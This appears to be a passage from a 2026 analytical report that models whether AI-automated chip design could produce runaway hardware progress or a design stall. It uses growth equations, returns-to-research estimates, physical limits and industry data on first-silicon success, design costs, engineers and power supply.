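Engineers can't learn from a real chip until it comes back from the factory. If design takes nine months and manufacturing takes six, they can measure the first chip in month 15. By then they are already designing the second, which they began in month 9, so the earliest chip they can plan around the measurements is the third, which they begin in month 18. If design takes three months, the first chip comes back in month 9, when the team is starting its fourth. Faster design would then mean more chips designed before anyone knew how the first one behaved, and a mistake in an early chip could spread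 to several later ones.

A runaway depends on the longest of these times. Better chips have to run AI in large numbers before they can produce better AI chip designers, and most of Jalapeño's output will arrive about 34 months after its first RTL code. Even with instant design, this would take 25 months. Overlapping generations let OpenAI start rounds more often but do not shorten any of them. Jalapeño also provides only part of what the loop needs, because it can run design agents but was not built to train better ones. OpenAI still relies on NVIDIA and others for training.

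Software can improve without waiting for a factory to make new chips. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's output more than double at some speeds in less than two weeks as OpenAI improved the programs running on the same chips. AI that writes better kernels can therefore increase its own computing power within days, until the programs use nearly all of the hardware's capacity.

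## Growth models of AI that improves its own hardware

Faster design can bring each new chip forward by months, but runaway progress requires each generation of hardware to speed up work on the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have measured how quickly this difficulty grows, and such estimates are used in growth models to calculate when automation would lead to runaway progress.

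### Eighteen times the research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth in transistors per chip with the research behind it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by this estimate each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start.

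These figures give an estimate of the returns to research, *r*, the percentage by which hardware improves for each 1% rise in cumulative research effort:

1. A doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 35% a year. (This is the same trend as the 41% a year given earlier, which compounds once a year.)
2. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is ln 18 ÷ 43 ≈ 6.7% a year, and Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%.
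3. When both quantities grow steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates, so *r* ≈ 35 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 5.

The estimate of *r* depends on which research is counted. If each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, research effort rose eightfold and *r* is about 7. A broad count gives a 26-fold rise and an *r* of 4.6. Intel's spending alone rose 347-fold, which would make *r* only 2.6, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects the growth of one company.

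*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why estimates of *r* are uncertain even with good spending data. Chipmakers also benefit from better scientific equipment and from research in neighbouring fields. If these contributions grow, some of the improvement attributed to chip research comes from elsewhere, and the estimate of *r* is too high.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, and it is not surprising that this takes more people. The objection is fair, but it does not change *r*, which only describes how effort and improvement grew together.

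By this measure, returns to chip research have been unusually high. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of only about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole.

### A slowdown and a runaway in one equation

A simple model connects research effort to hardware progress:

*g* = *a* × *R* × *H*^(−β)

- *H* is the level of hardware, with today's level set to 1.
- *g* is the growth rate of *H* per year.
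- *R* is research effort, also set to 1 today.
- *a* is the growth rate at the start, 0.35.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. It equals 1/*r*, so here it is 0.2.

With β = 0.2, each researcher contributes half as much to growth once hardware is 32 times as good, because 32^0.2 = 2. To keep *g* constant, *R* has to grow a fifth as fast as *H*, or 7% a year, which matches the industry's actual rate.

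Suppose design automation stops improving and companies stop adding researchers, so *R* stays at 1. The equation then gives *H*^0.2 = 1 + 0.07*t* after *t* years, and the growth rate is

*g* = 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.07*t*).

Growth slows to 21% a year after ten years and 11% after thirty. By then hardware is 286 times as good as at the start, compared with about 36,000 times if growth had stayed at 35%. This long slowdown, which never reaches a plateau, is the model's closest equivalent to Vinge's halt. Hardware would level off completely only if research effort collapsed or hardware reached a limit that the equation leaves out.

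Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that chips twice as good do twice as much research. *R* is then equal to *H*, and the growth rate is 0.35 × *H*^0.8. It rises as hardware improves, and the solution is

*H* = (1 − 0.28*t*)^(−1.25).

The bracket reaches zero after 1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 3.6 years, when hardware becomes infinitely good. The table shows how long different improvements take:

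| Improvement | Research effort fixed | Effort grows 7% a year | Effort grows with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 8.4 years | 6.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 100 times | 21.6 years | 13.2 years | 3.48 years |
| 1,000 times | 42.6 years | 19.7 years | 3.56 years |

No real hardware can become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before then. But the calculation gives a condition for runaway growth. If *R* rises in proportion to *H*, growth accelerates whenever β is below 1, or equivalently whenever *r* is above 1. Even the lowest estimate of *r* for chips, 2.6, is well above 1.

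### How much of the return belongs to design

An *r* of 5 describes design and process technology together, because Bloom and colleagues counted spending by equipment makers as well as chip designers. It therefore cannot show what would happen if AI automated only design. Their measure of success, the number of transistors, also leaves out most of what designers achieve. For example, shorter number formats made NVIDIA's GPUs far faster without adding transistors.

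One reply is that if process technology stood still and AI did all the design research, a runaway would require only an *r* above 1 for design, or just over a fifth of the combined estimate. An *r* that high seems plausible for the past decade of AI chips but less certain for the next, because designers have already used the easiest improvements.

Better design can also improve chips only so much on a fixed manufacturing process. ITRS estimated that fully custom circuits are 10,000 times as efficient as general-purpose chips, and AI chips have already achieved part of that gain. If AI automated only design, progress might therefore be rapid at first and then stall until transistors improved.

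### Why delays prevent infinite growth

In the equation, better hardware speeds up research as soon as somebody thinks of it, but real chips have to be manufactured first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) analyses the effect of this delay. It defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, and proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

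In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model of AI that improves its own hardware. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, they complete infinitely many doublings within four years. But if every doubling takes at least a month, they can complete no more than 48 in that time, so the computers' speed stays finite.

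However, a delay does not by itself make growth slow. Suppose each generation of chips does research for 34 months before the next generation replaces it. That is about the time from Jalapeño's first RTL code to most of its output. With the same starting rate and β as before, hardware improves as follows:

| Years | Total improvement |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2.5 times |
| 5.7 | 14 times |
| 8.5 | About 1,700 times |
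| 11.3 | About 4 trillion times |

The last figure is absurd, but it shows that a slow loop can still accelerate. The delay postpones the explosive growth from the fourth year to about the ninth. Something other than the delay, such as work that AI cannot do or a physical limit, must keep real hardware from following this path.

If AI takes over the work, Ord expects progress to start at the speed of human researchers and accelerate as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, progress may settle into fast but steady exponential growth. In Ord's account, it finally flattens as the technology approaches a ceiling.

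### The steps that people still do

Better computers have helped design better computers for decades without causing runaway progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI research may now differ in how large a share of the tasks AI takes over.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the idea of Baumol's cost disease to argue that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good people become at everything else. Jones and Tonetti built this into a model of automation based on historical data. Growth accelerates in their model, but very slowly, because tasks are "weak links", meaning that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks people still do limit output.

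The hardware model can include a simple version of this. Suppose that people do a share *s* of the research and always work at the same speed, while machines do the rest and speed up in proportion to *H*. If all the steps are necessary and nobody can do them in parallel, research effort is

*R* = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*H*),

which can never exceed 1/*s*. The time to reach a given level of hardware is then:

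| Share done by people | 32 times better | 100,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.3 years | 129 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 66 years |
| 10% | 4.4 years | 16 years |
| 1% | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 0% | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

If people keep 10% of the work, growth peaks at about 137% a year, a pace at which hardware improves almost fourfold in twelve months, when hardware is about 36 times as good as at the start. After that, growth slows but does not stop, because research effort approaches its maximum of ten while improvements continue to get harder. Growth returns to 35% a year when hardware is about 100,000 times as good as at the start.

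The same calculation applies to experiments and factories, which thinking faster does not speed up. A new material still has to go through a furnace, and a test chip still spends weeks in production, even if an AI interprets the results quickly. If such waiting takes up 10% of research time and nothing can shorten it, the outcome is the one in the 10% row. AI could probably reduce this share, but not to zero, by simulating more, choosing experiments better and running more of them at once. Running more experiments in parallel requires more equipment, and the accuracy of a simulation of a new material is limited by the physics in it.

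Whether weak links prevent runaway growth depends on how quickly they disappear. In the model, growth stays at least constant in the long run if the share of work that people do halves each time hardware improves 32-fold. If hardware improves at its old pace of 35% a year, the share has to halve every ten years. If it falls faster, growth accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. That is compatible with the slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model. The disagreement is mainly about the last few tasks, and the 2026 experiments with design agents suggest that in chip design these include deciding what to build and what to check.

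Better chips may do little to remove those tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI progress speeds up AI research. Greater capability lets AI do new kinds of task, while greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI workers. Models that represent research effort as a single number treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers.

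Chips that are faster but otherwise unchanged mainly let AI do more work at the same level of ability, as with Chislenko's very fast simulated insects. More computing power can also be used to train a more capable agent, but the result then depends on training methods as well as hardware. Runaway hardware progress therefore requires AI that can already do nearly every step of the research, or whose abilities improve along with the chips.

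### Three feedback loops

The research group Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could increase the resources for its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it improves chip design and manufacturing. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

| Loop | Time for one round | Returns |
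|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | *r* probably above 1 |
| Chip technology | Two to three years for a chip like Jalapeño; decades for a new kind of lithography | *r* about 5, for design and process together |
| Chip production | Usually years, to build and equip a factory | Does not depend on new ideas |

The range for software comes from Ord's examples. An agent can rewrite the program that controls it in seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Very fast loops usually change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest improves too. The slow end of the range for chip technology also comes from Ord, who thinks that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades.

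In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing. In the model, this means *r* is above 1, so software could accelerate its own progress even if the number and quality of chips stayed the same. The software estimate is closer to 1 than the hardware estimate, and measuring research effort by the number of human researchers leaves out the growing computing power they used for experiments.

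The production loop can run without new inventions. If machines can build all the parts of a chip factory, including more of the machines, then factories can multiply as a population does. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. By itself, the production loop leads to exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. That is not a runaway in the sense used here, but it becomes one if each generation of factories also takes less time to build than the last.

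The software and hardware loops strengthen each other, because the amount of research that AI can do is the product of the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. If the number of chips is fixed and both kinds of research grow together, software improves as *C* to the power *r*ₛ and hardware as *C* to the power *r*ₕ, where *C* is cumulative research effort. The amount of research per year is then proportional to *C* to the power *r*ₛ + *r*ₕ, and its growth rate keeps rising if the sum is above 1. With an *r*ₛ of 0.8, growth from software alone would slow down, but adding an *r*ₕ of 0.3 would be enough to make it speed up, if delays did not matter.

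Davidson and colleagues did a similar calculation for a whole network of research fields and included an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. By Ord's argument, no real loop takes zero time, so this result is better read as an estimate of when growth would become too fast for the model to describe than as a literal prediction.

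The economic loop depends on whether people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) pointed out that this depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is above one, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1%, so total spending rises and can pay for more research. If it is below one, spending falls as hardware improves. John Q thought the elasticity was a little above one at the time. The rapid growth in spending on AI chips suggests that demand is not currently holding back research.

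### A runaway on unchanged hardware

The software loop could produce a runaway even if hardware progress halted, which Vinge thought in 1993 would prevent one. Eth and Davidson conclude that if a software explosion occurs, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. In that case, a complete stall in chip design during those months would not stop the explosion.

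Vinge's connection made more sense when human-level AI still seemed to need much better hardware. If today's data centres are already powerful enough, a runaway no longer requires hardware progress, though that progress still affects how soon a runaway might start and how far it might go.

Existing hardware would still limit a software runaway in two ways. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Even the best possible algorithm also needs some minimum amount of computing for each task, so the gains from software must eventually run out. If AI surpassed human chip designers before then, Good's loop could begin and the halt in hardware would probably end. Otherwise, slow hardware progress would again be an obstacle.

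The reverse is also possible, since narrow AI tools could keep hardware improving while general AI made little progress.

### Do exponential inputs buy only linear gains?

The runaway case assumes that twice as much computing does twice as much research. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, challenged this kind of assumption in a 2018 blog post about computer chess. For more than 30 years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose along a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, self-improving machines would progress only slightly faster than linearly. John Q had mentioned weather forecasting as another possible case, since each improvement of the same size may need several times as much computation.

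Ord replies that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program's rating rises steadily, its odds grow exponentially. Chess is therefore not evidence that the gains are inherently linear, but this does not settle which scale matters for chip design, because a design agent with ten times better odds of winning some contest need not produce ten times as many useful ideas.

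The hardware model can show how much depends on this. Suppose that AI research effort rises only with the logarithm of hardware, so that each doubling of *H* adds as much effort as the original hardware supplied:

*R* = 1 + log₂ *H*.

This resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". Growth no longer becomes infinite, even without delays. It still rises from 35% a year to a peak of about 107% when hardware is 74 times as good, then falls back to 35% when hardware is about 8 million times as good.

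The resulting growth is much faster than Princeton CITP's formula gives, because that formula contains a second pessimistic assumption. It makes the absolute gain per year proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, which corresponds to a β of 1, so a constant research effort would add the same amount of hardware performance every year. Chips have improved much faster than that, with a β of about 0.2. Logarithmic returns to computing power would therefore rule out a runaway in hardware, but they would still allow decades of faster progress than today's.

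### Physical limits on efficiency

Physics limits how far hardware can improve, but none of these equations includes such a limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jalapeño's revised version is rated at 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. If each operation erases about 100 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the chip uses about 180,000 times as much.

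If efficiency kept improving by 30% to 40% a year, the recent rate for AI hardware, it would reach this limit in 36 to 46 years. Real circuits will probably stop well short of it, because a switch that uses so little energy makes frequent errors and because moving data also takes energy. If practical circuits need 100 times the minimum energy, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 1,800, which would take 22 to 29 years at the same rate. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limit, so reaching it might require a different technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than this minimum, but nobody has built a practical large computer that way.

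These limits matter most in the fastest scenarios. With a 34-month loop and full automation, the hardware in the earlier example becomes 1,700 times as good in 8.5 years. If all of that improvement came from efficiency, the hardware would reach the practical efficiency limit at about that time. With research effort fixed, a 1,800-fold improvement takes about 50 years. Runaway improvement in chip technology would therefore be brief, although it could compress decades of ordinary progress into its last few years. After that, total computing power could grow only as fast as people or machines built more chips and supplied more electricity.

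## How to tell a halt in chip design from a runaway

The early stages of a design stall or a runaway could look much like ordinary ups and downs in the chip industry. Hardware progress may slow for reasons unrelated to design, and it may keep its old pace for years while AI takes over more of the work. There are six main possibilities:

- In a design stall, better processes are available and customers want better chips, but companies cannot finish designs that use them.
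- At a physical limit, new processes no longer make transistors or wires much better.
- In a collapse of demand, companies could make better chips, but too few customers would buy them. Vinge's 2007 scenario is of this kind.
- In a shortage of factories or power, good designs exist, but companies cannot make or run as many chips as customers want.
- In steady progress, engineers and their tools keep hardware improving at about today's rate.
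- In a runaway, machines improve the technology they run on, and each improvement makes the next one come faster.

Each would leave different traces in six measurements:

| | Performance per watt of new chips | Engineer-hours per design | Time between generations | Designs that work at first manufacture | Unused factory capacity | AI in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design stall | Levels off | Rise steeply | Lengthens | Few | High for the newest processes | Weak at open-ended work |
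| Physical limit | Levels off | Rise, for smaller gains | Lengthens | Little change | Low while old designs still sell | Any level |
| Collapse of demand | Grows slowly | Little change | Lengthens | Little change | High for all processes | Probably disappointing |
| Shortage of factories or power | Grows more slowly if the newest process is scarce | Little change | Lengthens somewhat | Little change | None if factories are short, some if power is | Any level |
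| Steady progress | Grows 30% to 40% a year | Rise slowly | About two years | Varies | Low | Useful, but people lead |
| Runaway | Grows faster and faster | Fall towards zero | Shortens until manufacturing limits it | Most | None | Better than people at most work |

Slower growth in performance and a longer wait between generations each fit the same four of the six outcomes, all except steady progress and a runaway. Engineer-hours per design are a poor guide on their own, because they can rise for decades while progress continues, as they did after 1997.

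The decisive sign of a design stall is that better processes are available and affordable, yet companies cannot produce designs that exploit them. Four checks, in this order, would establish it:

1. Do simple test circuits run faster, or on less power, in the newest process? If not, the industry has reached a physical limit. Test circuits need very little design work, so their results depend almost entirely on the process.
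2. Can factories take more orders for that process, and can data centres power the chips? If not, there is a shortage.
3. Would the likely sales of a better chip pay for an ordinary design project? If not, the problem is demand.
4. Do new designs still arrive late, fail or perform no better than old ones? If so, and the first three answers were yes, the problem is design.

A shortage can hide a design stall for a while. If customers have reserved all of a factory's output for existing chips, its machines will stay busy until those orders run out, even if new designs slow down.

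### Designs for the newest processes

By this test there is no general design stall in December 2026, because companies are producing chips for the newest processes. In February, Broadcom announced that it had begun shipping the industry's first 2-nanometre compute chip, with four 2-nanometre dies in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies made with 2- and 3-nanometre processes (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). Tesla's AI5 has reached tape-out on Samsung's 2-nanometre process, according to Design & Reuse's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process*.

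However, these processes are getting harder to design for. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* that in late November TSMC previewed a design kit that combines AI agents with its own expertise. The kit is meant to speed up chip development as new processes become more complex. A factory has good reason to offer such help if difficult design rules might otherwise keep customers on older processes.

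Individual companies can also fail where the industry succeeds. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, but their programmes have not succeeded. Both companies can afford the newest processes and have an obvious use for the chips. These are the closest examples of the decisive sign, but OpenAI's success suggests that the cause lies in how Meta and Microsoft work, since all three companies can buy the same design tools.

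### Chips that fail the first time

The share of designs that work at first manufacture looks much more like evidence of a stall:

| Survey | Worked at first manufacture | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

The 2020 success rate comes from Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, and the other figures come from Siemens EDA and its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster. The success rate had stayed near 30% for about 20 years, which suggested that verification was keeping up with complexity. In 2013 Foster explained why the original productivity gap did so little harm. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that after the 2024 survey he called the new problem "Productivity Gap 2.0" and said that "what we're doing is not working".

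The latest fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 figure of 5% represents about 16 of the 320 people in the survey who worked on custom chips. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, far less than the drop of more than nine points since 2024.

Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the company recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and has used a sample provider since 2024. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described the 2024 sample as also coming from industry lists, so it is unclear when the method changed. The 2026 sample also had unusually many participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, whose chips are among the hardest to get right.

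The mix of companies designing chips has also changed. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster notes that the decline up to 2024 was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips rather than design them. If, for example, experienced teams succeed 25% of the time and newcomers 5%, then raising the newcomers' share of projects from 10% to 50% lowers the average from 23% to 15%, even though neither group has got worse. At these rates, the average would reach 5% only if newcomers ran every project, so experienced teams are probably doing worse too.

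Companies are also designing more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without a proportional increase in staff. That is at least six times as many. So a low success rate can accompany rapid progress. A company that rushes out nine chips in two years and has to correct all of them may still end up with more working products than one that spends 18 months getting a single chip right.

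Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four corrected versions. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set of masks at about $40 million once processes pass 3 nanometres, so four more sets would cost $160 million. Wong and colleagues say that manufacturing takes three to four months, so four extra rounds would add at least a year. This is a serious delay when competing products improve by a third or more each year, but the company still gets a working chip.

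The success rate will become less informative because it has little room left to fall. The number of corrected versions per chip and how late the final version arrives would be better measures for the next survey. If most projects went from needing one or two corrected versions to five or six, despite having enough staff and time, the case for a design stall would be much stronger.

AI is commonly used but has not yet reversed the decline. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across the process. Participants mostly use it to trace faults, write tests and analyse test coverage. The main obstacles are connecting it to existing tools, poor or missing data, and a lack of trust in its answers, rather than cost. The survey's figures include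 older machine-learning methods, and many of the chips covered were probably designed before the current agents existed, so the results do not show what those agents could do.

### What a new chip costs to design

The highest cost estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that IBS put the cost of designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Without the software, which includes programs that run on the finished chip, the estimate is $411 million.

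Even that estimate is probably too high for most companies, because it assumes a company that develops everything itself from scratch and uses no AI tools. Real companies reuse a great deal. Wong and colleagues say that only about 20% to 30% of the RTL code in most large chips is new work done in-house. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* reports that one customer saved 80 engineer-years by reusing blocks from the British company Arm.

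IBS has also lowered its earlier estimates. Between 2014 and 2018, its estimate of the cost of designing a chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million for a 16- or 14-nanometre process, and from $85 million to $51 million for 28 nanometres. Either the first estimates were too high or designs became much cheaper as engineers got used to each process. A similar reduction would bring IBS's 2018 figure for 5 nanometres down from $542 million to about $280 million. The startup Innovium built its first chip with $150 million.

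Large AI companies can afford to design a chip even at the highest estimated cost. If a company spread $725 million over 240,000 chips, roughly the number of Jalapeños in the data centre OpenAI has discussed, design would add about $3,000 to the cost of each. Epoch AI gives the release price of NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2022 as $34,000. For a maker of medical devices that needs 10,000 chips, design would add $72,500 to each, so it would use an older process or buy a standard chip. High costs can therefore stall chip design in small markets while it continues in the largest ones.

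### Engineer-hours and the supply of engineers

Nobody publishes engineer-hours per design for a representative set of chips. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, each new design needs 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as much work as one from a year earlier. They conclude that "a massive bottleneck has formed at the design stage".

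This cannot describe the long-term trend well. If work per design had grown by 25% a year, a project that needed 100 engineers in 1997 would need about 65,000 now, but leading-edge projects employ hundreds. SEMATECH gave the same 20% figure in 1997, so it may be an old estimate that people still repeat. Better evidence would be the hours that companies record for each project, with the hours saved by reuse and AI listed separately.

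The supply of engineers is a concern. According to Wong and colleagues, a third of American semiconductor workers are over 55, and many students who might have replaced them choose better-paid careers in software. *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* (In Business Phoenix) reports a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey and two industry bodies that the United States will need about 189,000 more semiconductor workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers. If the country keeps training people at the present rate, it will be 127,000 to 157,000 workers short, according to *157,000 workers short* (Washington Examiner).

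About 74% of these jobs are in manufacturing, which leaves at most 49,000 for design and everything else. The forecast also depends on companies building all the factories they have announced, and it does not count actual vacancies, as Kahl (2026) points out in *Experience Required*. The forecast is therefore better evidence of a coming shortage of factory staff than of a stall in chip design.

Kahl argues that companies make such shortages worse by hiring only people who have already done the job, which prevents others from gaining experience. Design agents could add to this problem if they take over the simple tasks beginners learn from. Companies would then need fewer junior engineers now but might later have too few experienced ones to decide what to build and what to test. If agents learned to make those decisions too, the shortage would no longer matter.

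### Factories and electricity

The industry shows no sign of much unused capacity at the leading edge. Wong and colleagues say that to secure supplies, chip companies increasingly have to tell suppliers early how many wafers, memory chips and packages they will need. Companies have announced more than $390 billion of investment in American chip factories, most of it in plants due to start production between 2026 and 2030. They would be unlikely to build so much if they expected too few designs to fill the factories, although their expectations could be wrong.

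Electricity is the clearest current constraint, and not only for OpenAI. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has argued that a data centre's revenue depends on how much its chips can do per watt. Shan and colleagues report that some companies generate their own power because connecting to the grid takes so long. For example, Elon Musk's AI company xAI generates much of the power for its Colossus 2 data centre on site.

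A power shortage can look like a halt in hardware progress even when chips are improving normally. The computing power of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If data centres could get no more electricity, their total computing power could grow only as fast as performance per watt, at about 30% to 40% a year. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see a sharp slowdown, even though performance per watt was improving as fast as before.

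Such a shortage also gives companies more reason to improve their designs. Shan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's Rubin systems produce 5.4 times as much text per megawatt as its GB200 systems did at a similar stage of software development. The owner of a full data centre can therefore increase its output several times over by replacing the chips, and will pay well for a design that allows this.

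### Vinge's symptoms in December 2026

Several of the symptoms Vinge listed can now be compared with what has happened. The table leaves out failed software projects and disasters in automatic systems because they could happen before either a halt or a runaway.

| Symptom | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware performance levels off | Only clock speed has |
| Demand for hardware falls behind | Absent |
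| Materials research stagnates | No sign at the leading edge, where companies ship 2-nanometre chips |
| Simple, regular hardware outlasts the rest | Absent, since memory in AI chips has improved more slowly than processors |
| Programming remains ordinary engineering | Mostly absent, since AI writes most of the code at leading AI laboratories |
| Very large databases exist, but no software can exploit them properly | Mostly absent, since language models learn from vast amounts of text |
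| Software is not good enough for hardware research | Partly present, mainly in verification |
| The best research groups lack engineers | Partly present, at least in verification |

The two partly present symptoms both concern design work, where a design stall would begin, but they have not yet produced the others. In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined disappointed enthusiasts asking in 2040 where the singularity was, so he might have considered 2026 too early to rule out his scenario. But if it were under way, all the symptoms should at least be growing, and demand and programming have moved in the opposite direction.

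### What AI can do in other fields

Vinge's argument for a design stall depended on machines being unable to do the non-routine part of the work. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

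Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to find such a proof, so the work was not routine. Either machines now have much of what Vinge would have called general intelligence, or original work needs less of it than he assumed. His premise looks weaker in both cases. The proof is also relevant to his phrase about automating complexity, because a computer can check all 17 million lines of the first version, which nobody could do by hand. A version of 76,000 lines followed within days.

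Chip design differs from mathematics in three ways that still leave some room for a stall. An architect has to decide what a chip should do, whereas anyone trying to prove a famous conjecture already knows the statement to prove. A chip is also useless if it is too large or uses too much power, while a proof is valid at any length. Finally, a failed chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes up months in the factory, but a failed proof wastes only computing time. Mathematics is therefore more like the parts of design that a program can check, such as adders and routing.

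Models look less capable in tests of messier work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A chip architect with these habits would produce competent variations on existing designs. The results are good evidence that people still have a role in 2026, but weak evidence that they will keep it, given how quickly the models have improved.

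### Agents that only repeat known designs

Suppose that by the end of 2029 design agents can turn a specification for any familiar kind of chip into a reliable layout, but have never invented an architecture better than the ones people invent. Some current results suggest this outcome. In *AIChipBench*, agents were much better at adapting a working accelerator than at building a new one. However, agents have also arranged a few small circuits in ways that seem new.

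Some measurements would then suggest a runaway, because engineer-hours per design would fall sharply and companies would release many more chips. But these chips would resemble each other, and improvement between generations would still depend on process technology and human architects. Progress would be steady as long as the architects kept finding good ideas, but design would stall if they ran out, even though machines did nearly all the work.

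Faster implementation might also help the architects. If choosing the architecture takes 10% of a team's time and agents do everything else almost instantly, the team can try ten times as many architectures and keep the best. This helps more if good architectures are rare but easy to recognise than if they are hard to think of.

Four kinds of data, collected from 2027 to 2029, could settle which is happening:

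- Performance per watt of successive chips in the same process. At the recent rate of 30% to 40% a year, chips should become 2.2 to 2.7 times as efficient in three years. If a new process supplies a factor of 1.3, architecture, circuits, memory and packaging have to supply the remaining 1.7 to 2.1. Chips made in today's 3-nanometre process would be the baseline.
- Contests between agents and human architects, with the same specification, process, memory and deadline. The chip's task should be newer than the agents' training data, so that they cannot copy a design. If both sides were equally good, the agents would win 15 or more of 20 contests only about 2% of the time.
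- Engineer-hours for each project, with architecture recorded separately from everything else.
- Unfilled capacity for the newest processes, together with the reasons customers give for not using it.

The likely interpretations are as follows:

| Gain in the same process by the end of 2029 | Other results | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
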